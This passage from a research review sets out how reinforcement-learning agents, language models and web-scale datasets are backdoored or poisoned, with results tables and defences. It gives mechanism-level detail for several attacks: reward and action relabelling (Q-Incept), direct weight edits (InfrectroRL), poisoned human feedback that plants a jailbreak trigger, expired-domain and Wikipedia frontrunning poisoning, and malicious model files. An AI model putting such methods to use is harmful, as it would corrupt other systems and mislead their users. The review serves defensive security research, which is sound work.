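The comparison somewhat favours SleeperNets because, in most environments, Rathbun and colleagues tried six combinations of settings for it and two for each rival, then reported the best result for each attack. Still, one of these tests directly supports the theory. In Car Racing, SleeperNets succeeded only 22% to 23% of the time when it did not subtract future rewards, and 97% to 100% of the time when it subtracted them in full. In Breakout and Safety Car, it succeeded 100% of the time either way, presumably because one wrong action there loses the agent little reward.

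These success rates measure how often the agent takes one chosen action, not how much damage it does. In the trading task, the target action was to bet everything on a fall in the price of bitcoin, but the agent could reverse the bet the next day and risked only one day's price change. The triggers were also convenient for the attacker. In the trading task, the researchers added an extra input to the agent's observations to serve as the trigger. In Safety Car, the trigger was a set of distance readings that reported obstacles on all four sides, although the environment had only one such obstacle.

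### Acting during a step or after the episode

In TrojDRL, the attacker works during the episode. At each step, it sees the current state and must immediately decide whether to add the trigger, then changes the reward after the agent acts. In SleeperNets, the attacker waits until the episode is over and edits the record before the agent learns from it, so the agent never sees the trigger while acting. Waiting also lets the attacker see what reward followed each action, which it needs to cancel the effect of later rewards on what the agent learns.

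Both attackers need the same access, since each has to break into the computer that trains the agent. To see how much the later timing helps, Rathbun and colleagues ran SleeperNets in Highway Merge without subtracting the future return, which kept its changes to the triggered rewards no larger than TrojDRL's. SleeperNets exceeded 95% success by altering 0.25% of steps. TrojDRL had to alter ten times as many to exceed 90%, and it reduced the agent's ordinary return by 11%. The test does not fully isolate the effect of timing, because SleeperNets, unlike TrojDRL, also corrects the reward before the trigger.

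Forcing the agent's actions is much less effective for an attacker than knowing the future. The agent tries the target action more often, but the action's consequences are as bad as before, so its value does not rise.

### Attacks that keep rewards within limits

Rewards of −9 and −15 would stand out in a game where rewards normally fall between 0 and 1. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) show that SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as high as +6 and as low as −5 in Q*bert, where the normal range is 0 to 1. A developer could catch both attacks with a rule that flags any reward outside the range. Many training programs also routinely clip or rescale rewards, which removes most of the attacker's changes.

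If the limits in the earlier example are −1 and +1, the attacker can't improve on the original bonus and penalty, and the agent prefers the other action by 14 to 11.

Adversarial inception overcomes this by changing the recorded actions as well. The attacker finds a step at which the agent took a good action, adds the trigger to the recorded observation, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. In the example, the agent took the other action and then collected future reward worth 15. The altered record attributes that 15 to the target action and adds the maximum reward of 1, for a total of 16. The agent learns that the target action works very well when the trigger is present, although it never took that action. In effect, the attacker is again mislabelling examples, with the recorded action as the label.

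The practical version of the attack, Q-Incept, trains a second network on the agent's records to estimate how good each action was. It mostly chooses to poison steps with unusually good or bad actions. After a good action, it substitutes the target action and records the highest reward seen so far. After a bad one, it normally keeps the action and records the lowest reward. In theory, if the value estimates are exact, the target action in a triggered state is worth at least as much as the best action in the same state without the trigger, and the optimal behaviour elsewhere does not change.

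Rathbun and colleagues tested all three attacks with rewards held inside the normal range, averaging over five training runs:

| Environment | Steps altered | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
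| CAGE-2 (defending a computer network) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Q-Incept's success depended mostly on replacing the actions. Without those replacements, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on CAGE-2. Halving the share of altered steps to 0.5% also cut its success rate there to 30.6%.

The results on Highway Merge are the most encouraging for defenders. SleeperNets had succeeded every time with 0.5% of steps altered, but once the rewards had to stay in range, it almost never worked, even with 10% altered. Q-Incept did much better but still failed more than a third of the time. All rewards in this environment are positive, so the attacker cannot punish the agent for ignoring the trigger. An episode also ends as soon as the car crashes, so the target action, merging right, greatly reduces the reward the agent can earn. Designing rewards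 this way may make an agent harder to backdoor, although Rathbun and colleagues did not test that separately.

### Triggers that need no tampering at test time

The attacks described so far require someone to alter the deployed agent's observations. Other researchers have used triggers that the attacker can produce by acting in the environment.

BackdooRL, by Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), attacks agents that compete against an opponent, and the trigger is a series of moves by that opponent. As Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Plan2Cleanse*, the attacker trains one network to imitate an agent that plays to win, but to switch to imitating one that loses quickly once the opponent has made the trigger moves. The attacker needs full control of training, but can then activate the backdoor just by playing against the agent.

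Chen and colleagues built backdoors of this kind into simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" that race an opponent to a goal. When the opponent made the trigger moves, the backdoored humanoid won 34.7% of its games, compared with 47.0% for a clean agent facing the same moves. The ant's backdoor was easy to set off by accident, since an opponent that moved at random found a working trigger within 1,000 games in 59% of trials.

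A trigger can also be a pattern that the normal environment could produce, which Ashcraft and Karra (2021) call an in-distribution trigger in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*. Their main example is a grid in which the agent has to reach a green square without stepping in lava. The trigger is a group of lava squares that form a cross or a T. When the agent sees it, the altered training environment rewards the agent only for stepping into one of those squares. After 40 million frames of training, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

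In Ashcraft and Karra's attack, the attacker controls the training environment, including its rewards, and treats the backdoor as a second task for the agent to learn. They found that training often succeeded when 10% to 20% of the data contained the trigger, for example with two triggered copies of the game running beside eight clean ones. That is hundreds of times the share SleeperNets altered in Atari games, but Ashcraft and Karra were not looking for the minimum. In Atari Boxing, they reversed the sign of the reward whenever a simpler trigger was present, and the agent averaged 52 without the trigger and −60 or lower with it.

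### How the attacker gets in

SleeperNets and Q-Incept alter very few steps, but the attacker needs far more access than someone who posts poisoned images online. Vyas and colleagues argued in 2025 that getting this access is highly impractical outside academic research, because the attacker would have to enter a secure training system, work out how its private code operates and run an attack script there unnoticed.

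The criticism is strongest for an outside intruder, since a malicious trainer already has all this access.

Vyas and colleagues propose two other ways to plant a backdoor. TrojanentRL hides the attack in the rollout buffer, the software component that stores an agent's recent experience during training. The attacker publishes a tampered version of a popular library, and developers unknowingly install it. The tampered code still changes observations and rewards during training, and retraining does not help if the developer uses the same library again. Attackers have compromised other software this way. Vyas and colleagues cite a case in which attackers slipped a malicious package called torchtriton into installations of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

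InfrectroRL edits the weights of a finished agent and needs no training data. The attacker picks one neuron in the first layer as a switch and disconnects it from every pixel outside the trigger area. Each trigger pixel $n$ gets the value $\Delta_n$ that excites the neuron most, either the brightest or the darkest allowed. The attacker then adjusts the neuron's constant term so that for a screen with pixel values $s_n$ its output is

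$$q(s) = \max\Big(0,\; \lambda - \sum_{n} |w_n (s_n - \Delta_n)|\Big)$$

where $w_n$ are the neuron's weights for the trigger pixels and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. If the trigger is exactly right, the sum is zero and the neuron outputs $\lambda$. Further edits amplify this signal through one neuron in each later layer until it decides the action. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and every weight has size 10, the switch turns off once the pixels differ from the trigger by a total of 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary screens are therefore very unlikely to activate it. The same precision would be a handicap on a real robot, where a camera never records a pattern exactly.

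These are the attack success rates that Vyas and colleagues report for six Atari games:

| Game | TrojDRL | BadRL | TrojanentRL | InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 98.9% | 100% | 97.2% | 99.3% |
| Breakout | 26.9% | 89.9% | 29.9% | 99.9% |
| Q*bert | 32.9% | 49.8% | 31.3% | 100% |
| Space Invaders | 26.8% | 99.8% | 23.5% | 100% |
| Seaquest | 99.5% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Beam Rider | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

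TrojanentRL contributes a new way to plant a backdoor, but the backdoor works only about as well as TrojDRL's, which does poorly in half the games. InfrectroRL's trigger almost always produced the target action and lowered the agents' scores by 73% to 100%. Without the trigger, the agents kept 85% to 100% of their normal scores. The larger of these losses, in Q*bert and Seaquest, might alert a user who knew the original agent's scores.

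Some agents learn only from a fixed collection of recorded experience. An outsider who contributed to that collection would have much the same access as someone who poisons a public image dataset. Demontis and colleagues found only one study of such an agent among the attacks and defences they surveyed, so there is little evidence about the kind of access outsiders are most likely to have.

### Rewards that come from people

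Outsiders may also be able to influence the rewards of chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model typically learns by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

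where $r(x,y)$ is its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. Someone who supplies comparisons can swap the two labels whenever the prompt contains a trigger. The reward model then learns to score bad answers highly in that case, and the attacker has poisoned the reward without touching the developer's computers.

Rando and Tramèr studied this attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). Their trigger was a secret word meant to make a model comply with any harmful request. They found this general backdoor considerably harder to plant than the narrower ones in earlier work on language models. One likely reason is that the reward model must learn the backdoor from the comparisons, and the language model must then learn it from the reward model's scores. The attacker also has to become one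 of the people who supply the comparisons, which is easier if the developer collects them from the public than from a small group of vetted staff.

### Filtering observations and monitoring neurons

A developer can begin by clipping rewards, which takes little effort and weakens the SleeperNets and TrojDRL attacks in most environments. Someone who receives a trained agent needs a different defence, because clipping works only during training.

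State sanitisation, a 2022 method by Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, cleans each observation before it reaches the agent. The user records clean episodes, works out the main ways in which normal observations vary, and removes any other variation from new observations. This should remove a trigger such as a white square in a corner that is normally black.

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis defeated this defence in Breakout by using a missing tile in the wall of bricks as the trigger (*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, 2024). Missing tiles are normal in Breakout, so the filter left the trigger in place, although the game's rules made that particular gap practically impossible. The filter also took several days to run, longer than the agent's training.

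Q-Incept's attacker defeated the same defence in another way. With an ordinary trigger in Q*bert, sanitisation cut the attack success rate to 18% while the agent still played well. The attacker then ran the trigger through the filter and trained the agent to respond to what was left. At every filter setting that Rathbun and colleagues tried, either the backdoor still worked or the agent could no longer play.

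Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis tried to detect triggers from the activity of an agent's neurons. They trained a clean and a backdoored agent in Ashcraft and Karra's lava grid and recorded the backdoored agent's neurons in 1,000 episodes with the goal in view and 1,000 with the trigger in view. Some neurons behaved very differently in the two cases. They then trained simple classifiers on the activity of 64 neurons in 10,000 clean episodes, so that anything unusual would raise an alarm. The best classifiers detected up to 92% of the episodes with a trigger, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. A self-driving car could respond to an alarm by handing control to a person, but if triggers were rare, nearly all the alarms would be false, as with detectors of backdoored models.

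Two other defences, SHINE and BIRD, retrain the agent. SHINE reconstructs the trigger and trains the agent to ignore it, while BIRD removes neurons that are sensitive to the backdoor. In Vyas and colleagues' 2025 tests, both repaired agents poisoned by TrojDRL but failed against InfrectroRL. After SHINE, for example, the agent poisoned by TrojDRL averaged 20.9 in Pong, where 21 is a perfect score, and the agent poisoned by InfrectroRL averaged −20.4. The evidence for SHINE is mixed even against simpler attacks. Chen and colleagues could not reproduce its published results, although they used the official code and exchanged emails with its first author.

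### Searching for the trigger in a simulator

Plan2Cleanse, the method of Chen and colleagues, needs neither the agent's weights nor clean data, but it does need a simulator. It treats the search for a trigger as a game against the agent. The program tries a sequence of opponent's moves, measures how much reward the agent loses, and tries more variations of the most damaging sequences. It scores each move by

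$$\hat{Q}(s_t, a_t) = r_t^{(-)} + \gamma \max_{a_{t+1}} \hat{Q}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

where $r_t^{(-)}$ is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. One very harmful continuation is therefore enough to give an early move a high score. This matters because a trigger may consist of many moves that look harmless one at a time.

Chen and colleagues compared this with random moves and with PolicyCleanse, an earlier method that trains a second agent to find triggers. Each method had up to 1,000 episodes per trial. The last three rows are for a simulated mobile-phone network, in which the agent assigns phones to base stations.

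| Backdoored agent | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Phone network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, trigger works fairly often | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The percentages are the share of trials in which the method found at least one trigger. It found no triggers in clean agents, which is reassuring because this kind of search might give a false positive for any weakness that an opponent could exploit.

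Once some triggers are known, the program can protect the agent during use. If the opponent makes a move close to a known trigger, the program simulates several possible responses and replaces the agent's action with the best one. This raised the humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, higher than the clean agent's 47.0%. Part of the gain must therefore come from planning ahead rather than neutralising the backdoor, and planning ahead would probably help a clean agent too. For the ant, PolicyCleanse did better, with a win rate of 40.3% compared with 31.3%.

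In Pong and Breakout, where the trigger was a patch on the screen, Plan2Cleanse did about as well as state sanitisation and BIRD, both of which need clean data. Each replacement action for the humanoid took about 2,000 simulated steps. In the phone network, each took only 50, and the average delay of 26 milliseconds is short enough for that application. A robot in a busy street would need a simulator that could predict its surroundings accurately and quickly. The method also protects only against triggers that its search has found, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare ones.

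## Measurements of public datasets and model repositories

Most of the experiments so far assumed that the attacker could get poison into the training data. Carlini and eight co-authors examined that assumption in "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical", a 2023 paper published in 2024 at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference. They measured how much of several public datasets an outsider could have altered and what it would have cost, and looked for signs that anyone had already done so. Other researchers have searched public model repositories for tampered models.

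### Lists of web addresses

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, because storage costs, copyright and privacy make it hard to distribute hundreds of terabytes of other people's pictures. Each user then downloads the images separately. The captions stay the same after publication, but each address delivers whatever the site's current owner puts there, so a user may receive different pictures from the ones the maintainer saw. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference split-view poisoning.

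If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, an attacker can register the name and control every address on the dataset's list that belongs to it, without breaking into the site.

In May and August 2022, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres and counted a domain as expired if none of the lookups found it. They then checked which of the expired domains were for sale. These are some of the results:

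| Dataset | Released | Images | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions (CC3M) | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
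| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

Older lists tend to contain more expired domains, but new ones can contain them too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough domains to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. The price is low because a single domain can host many images.

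Someone who buys an expired domain can poison a dataset only for people who download its images after the purchase. To measure how often people still downloaded the images, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests they received, without sending back any images. They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images listed on the six domains and at least half of its requests were for that dataset. For CC3M, these rules cut the number of IP addresses from 2,401 a month to 64. Over six months, the researchers still counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

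The true number is probably higher, because the rules leave out anyone who spread a download over several machines. But it is impossible to tell from the logs how many of the 800 led to a trained model that anybody uses.

### Whether control of the images is enough

Poisoning 0.01% of the training data was enough to plant a backdoor in Carlini and Terzis's earlier attack on image-text models. In that attack, however, the attacker also wrote the captions, while someone who buys an expired domain has to use the captions already on the list.

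Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose ten target labels, such as "apple". For each label, they picked 1,000 captions that contained the word and belonged to images on expired domains, keeping the total price of the domains to $1,000. They replaced all 1,000 images with copies of one unrelated picture, so that a model trained on the data would learn to call that picture an apple. In the same training run, they also tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion reject ten harmless pictures, using captions that LAION's records mark as unsafe.

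Each target took up very little of the data:

$$\frac{1{,}000}{400{,}000{,}000} = 0.00025\%$$

The model gave the attacker's label to 60% of the chosen pictures. The attack's success rate on the safety filter was above 90% in the main text and 90%, or nine of ten pictures, in the appendix.

These rates are rough because they come from one trained model and ten pictures per aim. Even if the ten outcomes were independent, six successes would be compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%. The experiment shows that an attacker can succeed without changing the captions. The researchers did not try fewer than 1,000 images, so the experiment does not establish the minimum number needed, and they did not test a backdoor.

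An attacker could buy 40,000 images for $60, 40 times as many as the attack used for each target. This comparison somewhat overstates what an attacker could do, because the cheapest domains may not host images with suitable captions. Deleting duplicate images before training would also have removed nearly all of the poison, although an attacker could presumably make the copies less alike.

### Snapshots of Wikipedia

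Text datasets have a related weakness. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live pages and instead publishes regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which developers use for training. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but nobody corrects the snapshots, so a page copied before the vandalism is undone stays vandalised in that snapshot.

The snapshot of the English Wikipedia takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict roughly when it will reach a given page. The snapshot would rarely capture a malicious edit made at a random moment, but the attacker can make the edit just before the snapshot reaches the page. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

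They made no edits to test it. They estimated its success from 18 months of edit histories, in which about 32% of the corrections came more than an hour after the edit they undid. If the attacker makes one edit to each of $N$ articles, the share that ends up in the snapshot is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\,(1-p_i)$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if the edit comes before the snapshot reaches article $i$ and 0 if it comes too late, and $p_i$ is the chance that somebody undoes it first. An earlier edit is less likely to miss the snapshot but gives volunteers more time. With the best timing, the share was 6.5%. Among the other languages the researchers examined, 22 of 35 were easier to poison than English, and the highest estimate was 25.3%.

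The researchers used pessimistic values for both ways an edit can fail, though they chose the best timing with hindsight. Their 6.5% figure is the success rate for one attempt at one article. Nobody could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, because mass editing would run into rate limits and bans. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant their gibberish backdoor. At a 6.5% success rate, an attacker would have to make about 3,850 edits around one snapshot to get that many into it, and would very likely be noticed. Someone who targets only one or two articles has a much better chance, since they can repeat an edit after a volunteer undoes it. The researchers did not train a language model on vandalised pages, so they did not measure how such edits would affect one.

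### Searching for past attacks

Datasets distributed as lists of image URLs had had this weakness for years, so Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had exploited it. They searched CC3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed owners since each dataset's release and now served different images.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" compared the original images of CC3M with those later served by every domain that hosted more than ten of them. Comparing the images' content revealed one suspicious domain, whose new owner answered every request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison, which counted any change to the file, flagged two more. Both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse and had re-saved the images in a different form.

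LAION-400M was harder to check because so many of its images had changed for ordinary reasons. By August 2022, about 183 million images on 4.2 million domains differed from the originals. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the largest number of changed images. Some of these domains were for sale or had removed their content, many still had the same owner, and none appeared malicious.

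The search is fairly good evidence that nobody had bought domains to poison CC3M on a large scale, but it could have missed a small attack because it skipped domains with ten images or fewer. Carlini and Terzis had needed only three poisoned pairs to make a model trained on CC3M misclassify a chosen picture. In LAION-400M, the search covered about one in a thousand of the domains with altered pictures. It also checked only for a change of owner, so it would not have caught a hacked website or owners who alter their own pictures, as some artists do. It would also have missed an attacker who restored the original images before the researchers downloaded them.

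### Integrity checks

Maintainers can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image. A hash $H$ turns a file into a short code, and any change to the file gives a different code. The maintainer computes $h_i = H(x_i)$ for the original image $x_i$ and adds it to the list. The user's software computes the hash of the image it receives, $x_i'$, and discards the image unless

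$$H(x_i') = h_i$$

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to publish hashes: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But three large datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

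A hash check also rejects images with harmless changes. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash, so a developer who required a match would lose two thirds of the dataset. Some hashes tolerate resizing and recompression, but an attacker can craft a different picture with the same hash. A hash also can't show whether the original was clean, so an image poisoned before the maintainer computed its hash would pass the check.

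The reviewers who accepted the paper by Carlini and colleagues objected that its attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing and reveals no flaw in the protection itself. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection. The objection bears on how original the attack is, but the reply matters more to whether the threat is real, because datasets are exposed when their developers don't use the protection.

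For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested randomising the order in which a snapshot captures articles, or delaying each snapshot's release to include corrections that trusted volunteers make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness.

All these figures are from 2022 and 2023, and nobody seems to have recounted the expired domains in 2025 or 2026. The datasets have since changed. According to *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the original release of LAION-5B is no longer available because of concerns about child abuse images and other unsafe content. Researchers now use a filtered version of part of it, and many of the links no longer work. A dead link is useful to an attacker only if its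 domain is for sale, so the number of dead links does not measure how much of the data an outsider could control today.

### Backdoored weights and malicious code

An attacker can also publish a finished model. The largest place to do so is Hugging Face, a website where users upload models and datasets for anyone to download. Reports of dangerous models there often conflate two different attacks.

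A model file can be malicious in two ways. The weights may contain a backdoor of the kind described so far. Weights are only numbers, so loading them does not harm the computer. Alternatively, the file may contain an ordinary malicious program as well as the weights. The program runs when somebody opens the file and may steal passwords or let an outsider control the machine. In this case, the model itself can be sound, and the attacker need not have poisoned any data.

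Some model file formats can carry programs. Pickle, a common Python format, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. Safetensors, a newer format, prevents this by storing only numbers, but it does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, because backdoored weights are also numbers.

Security specialists also use "backdoor" to mean hidden remote access to a computer, which adds to the confusion. JFrog (2025), a security company, writes that attackers are already trying to insert backdoors into pre-trained models, citing its own earlier report on malicious model files. In an architectural backdoor, which falls between the two attacks, the attacker adds operations to the model's structure that respond to a trigger. Some commercial scanners now check for architectural backdoors too.

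### Scans for malicious code

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes the most thorough published search for malicious code in model files. Over three months, the researchers scanned a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Their program extracted any code from the model files and traced what it would do, for instance whether it would collect information about the computer and send it elsewhere. People then reviewed the suspicious cases.

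The scan covered 705,991 models and found 91 with malicious code, or about one in 7,800. It also covered 176,386 datasets, of which only 6,578 came with a script that runs when a user loads the data. Nine of these scripts were malicious, including one that stole saved passwords from the Chrome browser. Ten of the models, all from one account, opened a connection through which an outsider could control the user's computer. The connections worked, although the models' pages said they were for research and warned people not to download them.

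The 91 include demonstrations by researchers that do no direct harm, so fewer than 91 were real attacks. But Zhao and colleagues had no collection of known malicious models to test their program on, so they could not say how many it missed.

Other scans report far larger numbers because they count different things. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. The company flags any file that can run arbitrary code, whatever the code is for. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that could run arbitrary code. Hugging Face had not labeled 1,347 of them "unsafe". *DITTO* (2026), which introduces a new scanner, counted popular recent repositories that still use pickle.

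| Scan | Searched | Found | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 models | 91 (0.013%) | Malicious code, including demonstrations |
| Protect AI, earlier scan | over 400,000 models | 3,354 (about 0.8%) | Ability to run arbitrary code |
| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models (about 3.7%) | Anything unsafe or suspicious |
| *DITTO* | 10,023 popular repositories | 929 (9.3%) | Use of pickle |

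The highest share is about 700 times the lowest, and most of that difference must come from the definitions. A headline about tens of thousands of unsafe models can be accurate even if fewer than a hundred are malicious.

The scanners that produce such flags often flag harmless models. JFrog examined the pickle models marked "unsafe" on Hugging Face and judged more than 96% of them to be false alarms. JFrog sells a competing scanner, but other evidence supports its finding. Zhao and colleagues found that model files contained 3,775 uses of a Python function that Hugging Face labels unsafe, and none was malicious. Hugging Face also acknowledges in *Third-party scanner* that code in model weights is not always malicious.

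*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that JFrog's scanner also marked harmless models as unsafe because they contained a Lambda layer, a component that can hold custom code. In the same tests, two malicious files in a less common format received the label "Safe" because none of Hugging Face's scanners could read that format.

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found 13,466 files in formats that allow code to run, and that Hugging Face's scanner flagged only 38% of them. This percentage measures which formats the scanner covered, so the other 62% were not necessarily malicious.

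Newer scanners do better on test collections. *DITTO* detected all 92 malicious models in its benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. Malicious models are much rarer on Hugging Face, however. Zhao and colleagues counted about 362,600 models in pickle-based formats, of which 76 contained malicious code. With the benchmark's error rates, a scanner would flag the 76 and about 2,500 harmless models, so only

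$$\frac{76}{76 + 0.007 \times 362{,}500} \approx 2.9\%$$

of its alarms would be correct. Moving to formats that cannot hold code may therefore help more than better scanning, at least against this attack.

### Scans for backdoors in the weights

Far fewer researchers have searched public models for backdoors in the weights. *CatchBackdoor* (2021) tested 200 models from the Caffe Model Zoo, an older public collection. Half estimated a person's age from a photograph and half classified gender. The paper's new method and two established ones all flagged three models as likely to have a backdoor, while most of the rest looked safe. Nobody knows whether someone planted backdoors in those three. According to the paper, the backdoors may be natural, like the ones Tao and colleagues found in ordinary downloaded models.

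For *SecurityNet*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 910 public image classifiers and ran Neural Cleanse, which searches for an abnormally small trigger patch, on some of them. Neural Cleanse flagged 20.9% of the models trained on CIFAR-10 and 13.7% of those trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The researchers had assumed that all these models were clean, and after inspecting the supposed triggers, they concluded that every alarm was false.

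The detector performed worse on other people's models than expected from the original experiments. These results are little help in estimating how many public models have backdoors, because the researchers assumed from the start that none of the models they tested did, and had excluded models published with papers on backdoors.

Backdoor detectors for language models have not yet been tested on a public repository. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research meant to lead to a practical scanner for openly published models. The method tries to make a model reproduce fragments of the poisoned text it has memorised, then looks for recurring phrases that could be the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the method detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output and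 raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The method may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

None of these scans confirmed that anyone had planted a backdoor in a public model's weights to attack its users. The scans covered a tiny share of the available models, and scanning all of them with the same detectors would probably still not establish whether such backdoors exist.

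### PoisonGPT

Huynh and Hardouin, employees of a French security company, showed in *PoisonGPT* that a model with altered weights could at least be uploaded to Hugging Face. They changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. They used ROME, a published editing method that adjusts the weights so that the model gives a new answer about one subject while its other answers stay largely the same. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model answered Yuri Gagarin. They uploaded it under the account name "EleuterAI", which omits the "h" in the real name.

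The edit involved no poisoned data and no trigger, so its effect is closest to that of targeted poisoning.

Huynh and Hardouin report that the edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points, and conclude that benchmarks can hardly detect such changes. But ToxiGen is about toxic language, so it would not be expected to reveal a false statement about the moon landing. A test of factual knowledge would have been fairer, although it too would have missed the edit unless it included a question about that fact.

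The demonstration did not show that people would be fooled. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research. Hugging Face disabled the account after the company publicly admitted what it had done. Huynh told the reporter that the demonstration was "mostly an educational example with little impact". The company was also advertising a product for proving where a model comes from.

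*Customization under Fire* (2026) studied small add-ons that change the style or content of an image generator's pictures. The researchers uploaded poisoned add-ons to Civitai, a popular sharing site, to test its checks, and kept them private so that nobody else would use them. They also uploaded harmless add-ons, and the example they show easily gained more than 100 downloads, which gives some idea of how readily people download models from strangers.

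Zhao and colleagues describe how attackers can use a trusted name without misspelling it, either by entering the account with leaked login tokens or by registering a name that a respected organisation has abandoned. The second method exploits the same weakness as buying an expired domain, since users keep trusting a name after its owner has changed.

*Privacy Backdoors* (2024) shows how a supplier can alter a model so that it later leaks information about the user's training data. It recommends that developers of large models publish checksums for their files so that users can tell an altered copy from the original. Published model files, unlike web images, should not change, so a strict check would reject almost no legitimate files. It would not protect users from a supplier whose original model already contained the backdoor.

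## Practitioner surveys and incident reports

Many organisations train models on private data, which searches of public datasets and model repositories don't cover. To find out whether attackers have poisoned those models, researchers have to ask the people who run them or study incidents that became public.

### The attack that organisations feared most

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. The researchers, all at Microsoft, went through a list of attacks and asked which one would harm the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing (copying a model by querying it), four chose backdoors and two chose evasion attacks. (The published counts add up to 29, although each organisation could pick only one attack.)

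These answers show what the organisations feared rather than attacks they had experienced. Only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst called such attacks "futuristic" and worried more about phishing and ordinary malware. Ten of the organisations were cybersecurity companies, so the sample also leaned towards people whose job is to think about attacks.

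Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages in 2016. One financial company mentioned Tay. It is doubtful whether anyone poisoned Tay, so the ranking may partly reflect a misunderstood incident.

Later papers made stronger claims. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) says several sources confirm that "poisoning is already carried out in practice", but the reference it gives is a technical survey of attack methods.

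### How many practitioners had seen poisoning

The best attempt to count real cases is by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. They asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, and 24 (17.3%) said yes. The researchers then asked for a short description of what had happened:

| Description | Respondents |
|---|---|
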